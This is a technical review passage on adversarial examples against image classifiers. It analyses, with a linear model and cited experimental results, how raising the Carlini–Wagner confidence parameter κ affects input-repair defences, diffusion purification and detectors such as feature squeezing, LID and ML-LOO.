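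Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, so an altered pixel disappears if its neighbours are unaltered. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that differ from patch to patch, but it preserves edges and other features that the patches share.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) reports that JPEG compression removes small variations much as rounding does. It also crops and rescales images, which keeps the change but shifts its position in the picture. Attacks depend on the exact position of the change, so shifting it can be enough to defeat them.

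An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter description and then rebuilds it. Meng and Chen trained the one in their MagNet defence only on clean images, so its output tends to look like a clean image.

A defender can also add noise. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) classifies 1,000 noisy copies of each image and reports the most common answer. In a preliminary experiment, the paper made nine adversarial examples, one for each wrong digit, from a single image of a zero, and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each. For most of the nine, the majority of the copies were classified as zero.

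Voting over noisy copies works only because real classifiers have curved boundaries. With two classes, a straight boundary and symmetrical noise, more than half of the noisy copies of a misclassified image would also be misclassified, so the vote would change nothing. The vote helps when the wrong class occupies a narrow region near the image and the correct class surrounds it. An attack that goes deeper into the wrong class should reach a point where the correct class no longer surrounds the image closely enough for the vote to help.

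### The repair limit

The linear model gives the κ at which repair stops working. Suppose a reformer removes a fraction ρ of the change and leaves the rest of the image alone. The whole change is worth m + κ logits to the wrong class. What remains after repair is worth (1 − ρ)(m + κ), so the wrong class leads by

(1 − ρ)(m + κ) − m = (1 − ρ)κ − ρm

The wrong class still wins if this is positive, which means

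κ > ρm / (1 − ρ)

With a clean margin of 6 and a reformer that removes 70% of the change, the limit is 0.7 × 6 / 0.3 = 14:

| κ | Wrong class's lead before repair | After repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.2 | repaired |
| 10 | 10 | −1.2 | repaired |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | tie |
| 20 | 20 | 1.8 | still wrong |
| 40 | 40 | 7.8 | still wrong |

At κ = 0 the correct class ends up ahead by ρm, which is positive for any ρ above zero. In this model, a reformer that removes 1% of the change and one that removes 99% both repair every κ = 0 example. A test at κ = 0 therefore can't distinguish a strong reformer from a very weak one.

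The limit rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. It is 6 logits for a reformer that removes half of the change, 14 for one that removes 70% and 54 for one that removes 90%. Expressing the limit as a distance avoids the problem that logits have no fixed unit. The attacker has to go 1/(1 − ρ) times as far as at κ = 0, or 3.3 times as far when ρ is 0.7.

The same formula applies to transfer if both classifiers have the same clean margin and ρ is the share of the gain that doesn't carry over to the second one. With a clean margin of 6, an example made at κ = 20 transfers if at least 23% of the gain carries over, while one made at κ = 0 transfers only if all of it does.

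Real reformers don't remove a fixed fraction of every change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers, a newer name for reformers, respond to small changes around an image. They seldom reversed a change and restored the original response. More often they suppressed the change or shifted it in a consistent direction. It is therefore safer to treat ρ as the share of the wrong class's gain that repair removes, by whatever means. That share can also depend on the size of the change. For example, rounding erases a change of 0.3 but enlarges one of 0.6.

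### Repair at different confidence levels

Most early tests of repair used κ at or near 0. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tried median smoothing with a 2 by 2 pixel window against the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings, which include κ = 0. They observe that such a simple repair works partly because the attack is so effective at finding tiny changes. Their fuller study of feature squeezing used κ = 10, according to Sharma and Chen.

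*Shield* (2018) also kept κ at 0 for JPEG compression, on the grounds that higher values took too much computation. Another widely quoted result, from an early test described in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), is that squeezing alone corrected between 84% and 100% of adversarial examples, but those examples came from two older attacks that have no κ setting.

*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) varies κ, but only from 0 to 4. Its filter measures how much detail an image contains, then rounds simple images to two levels per colour and detailed ones to six, and also smooths the detailed ones. On MNIST the filter restored the correct class for 919 of 995 adversarial examples at κ = 0 and 866 at κ = 4. On ImageNet it restored 91 of 98 at κ = 0 and 98 of 100 at each higher setting. Repair worked less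 often at κ = 4 on MNIST, as expected, but the range is too narrow to show where repair fails. With a clean margin of 6, for example, a reformer would need to remove only 40% of the change to repair an example at κ = 4.

Liang and colleagues' results show a clearer decline for a different attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. When they doubled that amount on ImageNet from 1/255 to 2/255 of the pixel range, the share of adversarial examples that the filter restored fell from 76% to 59%.

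The test of the noise vote was the most informative, because κ was raised until the defence failed. The test used examples made on the undefended classifier from 100 images per dataset, with every wrong class as a target. On MNIST, the attack's success rate rose from 0.2% at κ = 0 to 100% at a κ of about 20.

| Repair | Dataset | κ tested | At the lowest κ | At the highest κ | Clean accuracy before and after |
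|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | MNIST | 0 | 90.4% repaired | | 99.5% and 99.4% |
| Median smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 68.2% repaired | | 78.3% and 73.0% |
| Adaptive noise reduction | MNIST | 0 to 4 | 92.4% repaired | 87.0% repaired | not given |
| Noise vote | MNIST | 0 to about 20 | 0.2% of attacks succeed | all succeed | 99.4% and 99.4% |
| Noise vote | CIFAR-10 | 0 upwards | 2.6% of attacks succeed | all succeed | 90.1% and 90.1% |

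The noise-vote attacks count as successes only when the classifier reports the attacker's chosen class, so some of the failures may be images that it still gets wrong in another way. The two kinds of result in the table therefore aren't exact opposites.

The attacker needed 70% more distance than at κ = 0 on MNIST, and 100% more on CIFAR-10, to reach 100% success against the noise vote. Setting 1/(1 − ρ) equal to 1.7 and 2.0 gives ρ of 0.41 and 0.50, so by this measure the vote is equivalent to a reformer that removes 41% to 50% of the change. The vote improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but by much less than one might infer from the drop in attack success from 100% to 0.2%.

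Comparing attacks supports the same reading. Attacks that found smaller changes generally did worse against the vote, probably because their examples stayed closer to the class boundary. On MNIST, the L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image without the vote but on only 0.1% with it. The fast gradient sign method, which needed a 47% larger L∞ distance, succeeded on 38% of images without the vote and 11% with it.

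### Diffusion purification

The usual reformer is now a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure, a purifier of this kind, the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes its two stages. The defender first adds random noise to the image for a chosen number of steps, t*. The diffusion model then removes noise for the same number of steps, and the new image goes to the classifier.

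Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, proved that clean and adversarial images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the trade-off for the defender, who must add enough noise to remove the adversarial change but not so much that the image loses its meaning.

The mathematics of the noise shows why a larger change should be harder to purify. Suppose the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean image and of its adversarial version. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is then

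‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²)

where δ is the adversarial change. If the L2 distance doubles, the defender has to double σ to hide the change equally well. In Sharma and Chen's CIFAR-10 results, raising κ from 10 to 70 multiplied the distance by ten.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) adds noise for 100 of a possible 1,000 steps. Applied evenly to every pixel, this schedule would give σ of about 0.17 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is more than five times the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel in its CIFAR-10 test (8/255, or 0.031). Multiplying σ by ten would give 1.7, which would make an image unrecognisable. A purifier tuned for a low κ therefore can't counter examples made with a high κ just by adding more noise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) instead adjusts the amount of noise for each image.

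The formula covers only the noise stage. The diffusion model then rebuilds the image from what it learned in training, and it may remove a change that is still detectable in principle. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well purification holds up at high confidence, but most recent experiments have not tested this. They fix a distance budget instead of a margin. *MANI-Pure*, for example, allows an L∞ distance of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or an L2 distance of 0.5 on either.

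These budgets are not equivalent to κ = 0. On the CIFAR-10 network that Sharma and Chen attacked, an L2 distance of 0.5 is about halfway between the average distances for κ = 10 and κ = 30. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the attacks on purifiers take the purifier into account. Still, testing at a single budget doesn't show how quickly repair fails at larger budgets.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) tests against the Carlini–Wagner attack at only one budget, listed as an L2 distance of 8/255. If that figure is literal, the test is very weak, because Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 0.17, more than five times as much, to reach even the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0.

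*Keep It Real* (2025) is one of the few studies to test purification at more than one attack strength. It attacked a diffusion purifier with L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 64/255, but used only 100 images and did not vary κ. A further attack succeeded against a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Such computing demands help explain why none of these studies has measured purification across the full range of attack strengths.

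The same paper describes how these defences are hard to score because a diffusion purifier can turn one input into several visibly different outputs, and the classifier may get some of them wrong even when the input is clean. An image may therefore have a chance of repair that should fall as κ rises, rather than a sharp repair limit.

Current purifiers still fail to repair many attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a version that classifies 70.0% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its accuracy falls to 36.5% under an L2 attack and 24.4% under an L∞ attack. A second version reaches 29.9% under the L∞ attack. These results can't show the effect of confidence, because the two attacks use different norms and neither varies the confidence parameter κ.

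### What stronger repair costs

A defender could respond to a higher κ with stronger repair, but stronger repair also damages clean images. The repair limit assumed that the reformer leaves the clean image's margin at m. If repair reduces that margin to m′, the wrong class wins when

κ > m′ / (1 − ρ) − m

With m = 6 and ρ = 0.7, the limit is 14 if repair leaves the clean margin at 6, but only 4 if repair cuts it to 3. A reformer that removes more of the change can still have a lower limit if it also reduces the clean margin. For example, one that removes 80% of the change but halves the margin has a limit of 9, compared with 14 for one that removes 70% and leaves the margin unchanged.

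The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the images. Two-by-two median smoothing lowered it by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. The region-based classification study reported that MagNet as a whole reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 86.8%. Xu and colleagues found that MNIST digits look almost the same with one bit per pixel, while colour photographs visibly lose detail below four bits per colour channel. One bit per channel leaves a greyscale pixel with 2 of its 256 possible values and a colour pixel with 8 of about 16.8 million.

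Liang and colleagues measured the effect of coarser rounding. Their detector flags an image if filtering changes its class, so it wrongly flags a clean image when filtering changes that image's class. On ImageNet, rounding to six levels changed the class of 85% of adversarial examples, and about 9% of the flagged images were clean. Rounding to two levels changed the class of 94% of adversarial examples, but 42% of the flagged images were clean. Heavier smoothing had a similar effect. Liang and colleagues conclude that filtering can hardly undo a large change without damaging the content of the image.

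In the noise vote, the noise is increased until any more would lower accuracy on a held-out set of clean images. This gave a range of 0.3 either side of each pixel value on MNIST and only 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The need to preserve clean accuracy therefore limits the strength of the repair, and an attacker can raise κ until the repair fails.

### A change that repair removes completely

Higher confidence does not make an example harder to repair if the reformer removes the entire adversarial change. With ρ = 1 the repair limit is infinite, so no κ is high enough to exceed it.

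If a reformer replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, an attack that raises one pixel in each pair and lowers the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, whether that amount is 0.05 or 0.4. Raising κ then takes the image further from the original without helping it survive repair. An oblivious attack can make such changes by accident, because its objective doesn't account for what the reformer will remove. To defeat repair, an attack needs more than distance from the original, because some of the change must also get through the reformer and still favour the wrong class.

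No useful reformer can completely remove every kind of change. Any image y equals a given image x plus the change y − x, so a reformer that turned x plus any change back into x would turn every image into x. A useful reformer can completely remove only some kinds of change, and others can get through. For example, a 3×3 median filter erases a single altered pixel in a flat area, no matter how much that pixel was changed, but leaves the middle of a large altered block untouched.

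A reformer rarely removes adversarial changes entirely, even when they seem ideal for it. The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changes a few pixels heavily, which median smoothing should handle best. When Xu and colleagues tested smoothing with a 2 by 2 window, it repaired 71% of untargeted L0 examples on CIFAR-10 and 82% on MNIST, compared with 68% and 90% for L2.

Coarse rounding comes closer to repelling high-confidence examples. Ravikumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with only one or two bits per colour, and examples made at κ = 30 on other networks rarely fooled them. With two bits, each of the four levels covers about a quarter of the range of pixel values. On SGD-trained ResNet18 networks, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.086 at κ = 30. Most altered pixels therefore stay within the same level, and rounding erases their changes. Pixels near the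 edge of a level can jump to the next, which enlarges their changes. A higher κ should push more pixels over an edge and weaken the protection, but Ravikumar and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on these networks only at κ = 30.

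## Detection: when higher confidence exposes an attack and when it hides it

The argument's third premise is that the further an attack moves an image, the more easily a detector recognises it. Raising κ helps a detector only if it makes the image's score more abnormal. This happens with some scores, but with others a higher κ makes the attack look more like a clean image.

### Reconstruction error

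An autoencoder that has learned only from clean images tends to rebuild them accurately and to rebuild anything else badly. A detector can feed it an image x′, get back a rebuilt image A(x′), and measure the gap between the two:

‖x′ − A(x′)‖

This is the reconstruction error, which MagNet uses as one of its detection scores.

Suppose the autoencoder in the linear model rebuilds clean images perfectly and removes a fraction ρ of any adversarial change. The reconstruction error is then ρ times the distance, or ρ(m + κ)/g. With a clean margin m of 6, a gain g of 10 logits per unit of distance and ρ = 0.7, the error is 0.42 at κ = 0, 1.4 at κ = 14 and 3.22 at κ = 40. Real autoencoders also make errors on clean images, so the defender has to set the threshold above zero. With a threshold of 1.0, the detector misses every attack with κ below about 8 and catches every attack with κ above that,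 which is consistent with the third premise.

The pattern depends on the autoencoder removing some of the change. If it reproduces the change exactly, ρ and the reconstruction error are both 0 at any distance.

### Unusual activations

SafetyNet is a detector based on Lu and colleagues' hypothesis that adversarial images produce patterns of activity in a classifier's late layers that clean images don't. The units in these layers output zero unless their input is positive. SafetyNet converts each output to a 0 or a 1 by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, outputs of 0, 2.3, 0.1 and 4.0 become the code 0101. A second version uses four levels per unit.

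A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then compares the code with stored codes from its training images. It measures the similarity of two codes as

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d² is the number of units on which two binary codes differ and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. It adds up the similarities with learned weights, positive for one kind of training image and negative for the other, and the total decides whether to reject the image.

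Lu and colleagues' main evidence that confident errors are easier to detect comes from DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the class changes. Its examples often escaped detection. On ImageNet, Lu and colleagues also ran a version that had to find a class outside the original image's top five. This requires a larger change, and the detector caught these examples much more easily. The comparison is indirect evidence about confidence because it varies the choice of class and doesn't control the margin.

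*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes a closer comparison, using two versions of an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. One version stops as soon as the classifier is wrong, and the other always takes 50 steps, which usually carries the image well past the class boundary. One of the detectors tested in the paper used kernel density, which measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of clean training images.

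A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the kernel-density detector's AUC was 68% for the version of the attack that stops early and 99% for the version that continues. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it rose from 77% to more than 99%. On MNIST, it was about 98% for both.

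These results support the premise behind detectors that measure how far an image's activations lie from normal, although neither version of the attack has a κ setting. But being near the boundary doesn't always hide an attack. The same detector reached an AUC of 91% on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings, where κ is 0.

### Low confidence as a warning sign

A classifier is often unsure about an image close to a class boundary, so a defender could reject uncertain predictions. Lu and colleagues added such a rule to SafetyNet. On CIFAR-10, the rule rejects an image if the second-highest class probability is more than a quarter of the highest, and on ImageNet if it is more than half.

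These limits correspond to small margins of 1.39 logits on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on ImageNet, below which the rule rejects an image. An oblivious attacker who sets κ to 2 avoids both rules.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on attacks that try to fool a classifier and its detector together. They ran these attacks against SafetyNet and against an older detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier's inner layers. The CIFAR-10 results were:

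| Images | Detector under attack | Average top probability | Rejected by the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 95.5% | 7.2% |
| L0 attack | SafetyNet | 74.0% | 43.6% |
| L2 attack | SafetyNet | 69.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepFool | SafetyNet | 73.7% | 63.2% |
| L0 attack | Attached network | 95.7% | 4.0% |
| L2 attack | Attached network | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| DeepFool | Attached network | 73.7% | 63.2% |

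The L0 and L2 attacks on the attached network produced predictions about as confident as those for clean images. The rule rejected a smaller share of these attacks than of clean images, so it was worse than rejecting images at random.

Against SafetyNet, the same attacks ended with low confidence, and the rule cut the share of L2 attacks that were both misclassified and undetected from 18.7% to 7.3%. For the attached network, that share fell only from 12.3% to 11.6%. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off, since attacks seem unable to get past SafetyNet's detector without losing confidence. But turning activations into codes also removes most of the gradient that an attack would follow, so the confidence may be low partly because the attacks searched poorly.

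Xu and colleagues expected a rule like this to catch weak attacks easily, so they tuned the attacks in their feature-squeezing study to produce confident errors. Their classifiers' top probability averaged more than 99% on clean MNIST images and 92% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

A more elaborate way to measure uncertainty is to run the classifier many times, each time switching off a random half of the units in certain layers. If the predictions vary a lot, the classifier is unsure. Ma and colleagues trained such a detector on a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, then tested it on their two iterative attacks. Its AUC was 82% for the version that stops at the boundary and 2.65% for the version that continues past it.

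An AUC this far below 50% means the attack changed the score strongly, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector had learned. The predictions for these images varied even less than those for clean images. If the detector had flagged low variation, its AUC would have been about 97%, the same as Ma and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 when they trained it on this attack. On MNIST, however, the AUC was only 25% even when the detector was trained on this attack.

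Unusually high confidence can reveal an attack, but a detector that rejects only low-confidence images will miss it. A defender could reject images at both extremes of confidence, but this would also reject clean images that are unusually easy to classify.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues compare the classifier's predictions before and after squeezing by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This score, the L1 distance, ranges from 0 when the two sets are identical to 2 when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another class afterwards.

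They combine several ways of simplifying the image and keep the largest score. They use one-bit rounding and median smoothing on MNIST, and five-bit rounding, median smoothing and non-local smoothing on CIFAR-10. They choose the threshold from a set of clean images so that at most 5% of them score above it, which gives 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10.

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing affects clean images differently in the two datasets. It hardly changes the classifier's predictions on MNIST, but it changes some predictions on CIFAR-10 so much that the detector has to tolerate large disagreements. One-bit rounding of CIFAR-10 images needed a threshold of 1.9997, almost the maximum, and detected only 1.3% of successful attacks.

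Xu and colleagues detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 with their chosen combinations. On both datasets, they caught every L2 Carlini–Wagner example, all of which were made at κ = 10.

Sharma and Chen kept the classifiers, the squeezers and the thresholds, and raised κ. Their attacks were oblivious. The results are the percentages of 100 images per dataset for which the attack succeeded against the detector:

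| Dataset | κ | Carlini–Wagner, any wrong class | Carlini–Wagner, least likely class | Elastic-net, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 24% | 80% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 91% | 95% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 6% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

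Higher confidence can hide an attack, with each increase in κ helping it get past the detector until it succeeds on nearly every image. On MNIST, one defence stopped every untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 10 but only 13% of them at κ = 40.

The table also shows a weakness to untargeted attacks, separate from the effect of raising κ. Xu and colleagues used only targeted versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sharma and Chen confirmed that these fail at κ = 10, but on CIFAR-10 the untargeted attack succeeded on 32% of images at the same κ. At κ = 30, the untargeted attack succeeded on 78% of images, while the attack targeting the least likely class succeeded on 6%.

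Sharma and Chen's iterative gradient attack gave a similar result. With a larger L∞ budget, it succeeded on every image in both datasets when the goal was any wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to a pixel value was 0.07, and the images still looked much like the originals. On MNIST, the largest change was 0.9, and the distortion was obvious.

Xu and colleagues' results had already suggested that their detector could miss some stronger changes. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful examples from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterative version. They suspected that these attacks make changes too large for squeezing to undo. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the L∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack made larger changes than the iterative attack, measured by both L2 and L∞, yet the detector caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner examples.

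### Why the squeezing score disappears

The score falls close to zero at high confidence because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are two classes and squeezing acts like the reformer in the repair-limit example, with a clean margin m of 6 and ρ = 0.7. At κ = 40, squeezing cuts the wrong class's lead from 40 logits to 7.8, but that class's probability only falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.9996. The two sets of probabilities differ by about 0.0008 in L1, which is below even the MNIST threshold of 0.0029.

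Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the drop visible again. At T = 10, the leads of 40 and 7.8 become 4 and 0.78. The wrong class's probabilities are then 0.982 and 0.686, and the L1 score is about 0.59. The table gives the scores for other values of κ:

| κ | Lead after squeezing | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.2 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −3.9 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
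| 4 | −3.0 | 1.87 | 0.35 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 1.54 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 0.016 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 7.8 | 0.0008 | 0.59 |

At T = 1, the score rises because the classifier gives the wrong class more probability before squeezing but still predicts the correct class afterwards. The score peaks near κ = 4, then falls as squeezing stops restoring the correct class. Past the repair limit of 14, the classifier predicts the same wrong class before and after squeezing, and the score soon vanishes. Detectors and reformers that rely on squeezing both fail here because squeezing no longer changes the predicted class.

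The threshold determines which attacks the detector catches. With the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the detector in this example catches attacks up to κ of about 36. With the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, it catches only those with κ between about 0.4 and 13. It misses the attack at κ = 0 because the two classes start with equal probabilities, so the score can't exceed 1 even if squeezing restores the correct class with certainty.

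The clean margin and ρ are invented, so these limits aren't predictions for Sharma and Chen's networks. But the example shows why detection can fail suddenly as κ rises, and why a high threshold makes it fail earlier. It also suggests why the elastic-net attack, whose largest pixel changes survive one-bit rounding, did so well on MNIST. Lowering ρ from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the highest κ that the detector catches with the MNIST threshold from about 36 to 19.

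A higher temperature isn't better at every confidence level. At κ = 1, the score is 1.42 at T = 1 and 0.24 at T = 10. Temperature also changes the scores of clean images, so the defender has to choose a new threshold. If every clean image has a margin of 6, a clean image that scores 1.14 at T = 1 scores 0.31 at T = 10. With those two scores as thresholds, the detector at T = 1 catches the κ = 1 attack and misses the κ = 40 attack, while the detector at T = 10 does the opposite.

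Running both detectors covers a wider range of κ. In this example, T = 10 catches attacks with κ from about 3 to 71, so the pair covers about 0.4 to 71. The pair will also reject more clean images unless the defender raises the thresholds. An attacker can still escape detection by raising κ further, if the classifier and the limits on pixel values allow it.

The softmax, not the squeezing, causes the saturation. If the detector compared the leads directly, it would measure a drop of ρ(κ + m), which grows with κ as the premise requires, from 4.9 logits at κ = 1 to 32.2 at κ = 40. The premise can therefore hold or fail for the same squeezed image, depending on whether the detector compares logits or probabilities.

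Recent detectors still look for unstable predictions. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) say that early confidence-based detectors assumed an attack lowers confidence, and note that an attacker can keep it high. Their detector makes ten altered copies of each image, with operations such as flips, blur and compression. It measures how often the predicted class changes, how uncertain the predictions are, and how much the activations in early and middle layers vary.

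On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, AEGIS reached an AUC of 96.1% for the fast gradient sign method and 94.2% for PGD. These figures are reported by attack type, so they don't show how detection changes with κ. The two-class example suggests that class changes and uncertainty should become weaker signals once the wrong class leads by enough to survive the alterations. The measurements from inner layers don't pass through the softmax, so they may weaken less.

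### Detectors trained on attacks

A detector can learn from examples which scores are suspicious instead of being given a rule. Ma and colleagues trained one using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data appear to fill around a given point.

The idea comes from how volume grows. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. If doubling the search radius around a point finds four times as many neighbours, the surrounding data behave as though they were two-dimensional. If it finds eight times as many, they behave as though they were three-dimensional. In practice, the estimate uses the distances r₁, …, rₖ from the image to its k nearest neighbours, in order of distance:

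LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

Here k is the number of neighbours and is unrelated to κ. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7. Distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because the number of neighbours grows much faster as the radius approaches 4.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a higher LID because such images lie slightly off the thin region that clean images occupy and have neighbours from more than one part of it. They computed a separate LID from each layer's activations, usually using 20 neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noisy ones.

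Ma and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 99% against the Carlini–Wagner attack on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the attack's default settings and left the effect of its confidence to future work. Others then found that high-confidence examples got past the detector.

It remained possible that the detector had failed only because it had never seen such examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this by training a separate detector for each κ. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, and also trained a detector on all five confidence levels together. The detection rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack were:

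| κ | CIFAR-10, trained at the same κ | CIFAR-10, trained on all five | MNIST, trained at the same κ | MNIST, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% | 37% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% | 31% | 32% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on attacks at κ = 40 caught only 40% of them. Its AUC was 83%, compared with 99% for the detector trained and tested at κ = 0. AUC covers every possible threshold, so a badly chosen one doesn't fully explain the decline. On MNIST, detection fell until κ = 30 and then partly recovered.

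Training the detector on all five confidence levels halved its detection rate for low-confidence attacks (κ = 0) on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference from κ = 20 upwards. Lu, Chen and Yu found this surprising because more varied training data normally helps.

Saturation in the last layer may again explain this. Ma and colleagues found that LID separated adversarial images from clean ones best in the deeper layers, especially after the softmax. An example at κ = 0 divides its probability between at least two classes, unlike most clean images. At κ = 40 nearly all the probability is on one class, as it is for a typical clean image of that class. The softmax output, which revealed the low-confidence attack most clearly, then provides little information. Lu, Chen and Yu used all the layers together, so their results can't confirm this.

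Detection also depends on the type of attack. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the matched detector caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples but only 43% of elastic-net examples chosen for the lowest combined L1 and L2 penalty. Detection of this elastic-net version rose to 60% at κ = 10, then fell to 41% at κ = 40. The detector performed best against Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0, the one setting at which Ma and colleagues had reported results for that attack.

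Lu, Chen and Yu also made examples on a different network and tested them on the defended one. On CIFAR-10, most of the Carlini–Wagner examples failed even without a detector, as the defended classifier still got 96% of them right at κ = 0 and 84% at κ = 40. The detection rate rose from 1% to 18% between those two settings, apparently in line with the premise, but with so many failed attacks included, it is weak evidence of how well the detector catches successful ones.

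Even in that test, the attacker gained from a higher κ. The share of examples that got past the detector and were misclassified rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. On MNIST, where transfer works much better, that share rose from less than 1% to 61%, while the detection rate rose only from 26% to 36%. A higher detection rate therefore doesn't mean a safer system if successful attacks increase faster.

### Training on mixed confidence levels

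In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found the opposite trend for LID and several other detectors. Their own method first sets each pixel value to zero in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. These falls vary more across pixels on an adversarial image near the boundary than on a clean image. The difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the falls can serve as a detection score.

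This score also saturates. Suppose that removing a pixel lowers the wrong class's lead over a single rival by 0.5 logits. The wrong class's probability falls by 0.11 if the lead was 1 logit, but by only about a billionth if it was 20. Yang and colleagues found that the basic score worked poorly at high confidence, so they repeated the calculation for units in the middle layers, whose outputs aren't squeezed between 0 and 1. Their version, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), uses logistic regression to combine the measurements from different units.

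They trained ML-LOO and three other detectors on 1,000 CIFAR-10 attacks, each with κ chosen at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. One of the others uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of a class, allowing for how much they normally vary. Each cell gives the AUC, followed in brackets by the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 5%:

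| Detector | κ = 0 | Mixed κ, 1 to 29 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 45% (6%) | 65% (6%) | 82% (43%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% (10%) | 64% (14%) | 97% (90%) |
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | 62% (9%) | 62% (17%) | 83% (59%) |
| ML-LOO | 71% (21%) | 84% (42%) | 99% (94%) |

All four detectors did best at κ = 50. ML-LOO was the best at every level, but it caught only 21% of the κ = 0 attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied PGD's L∞ budget. ML-LOO's AUC was 77% with a budget of 0.005 and more than 99% with 0.03.

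The two sets of LID results show different trends but nearly agree at high confidence, where the AUC was 83% at κ = 40 for Lu, Chen and Yu and 82% at κ = 50 for Yang and colleagues. They disagree at κ = 0, where the AUC was 99% with matched training, 84% with Lu, Chen and Yu's mixture and 45% with Yang and colleagues' mixture. Whether detection appears to improve or worsen as κ rises therefore depends mostly on how well the detector detects the lowest-confidence attacks.

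The training levels probably explain much of this. Lu, Chen and Yu included κ = 0 in their mixture, while Yang and colleagues started at κ = 1. Yang and colleagues trained on neither κ = 0 nor κ = 50, but their detector's errors differed between the two. A detector trained on large departures from normal can recognise larger ones, but may miss smaller ones. The two groups also used different classifiers, so the same κ may not represent the same strength of attack.

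### The form of the premise that survives

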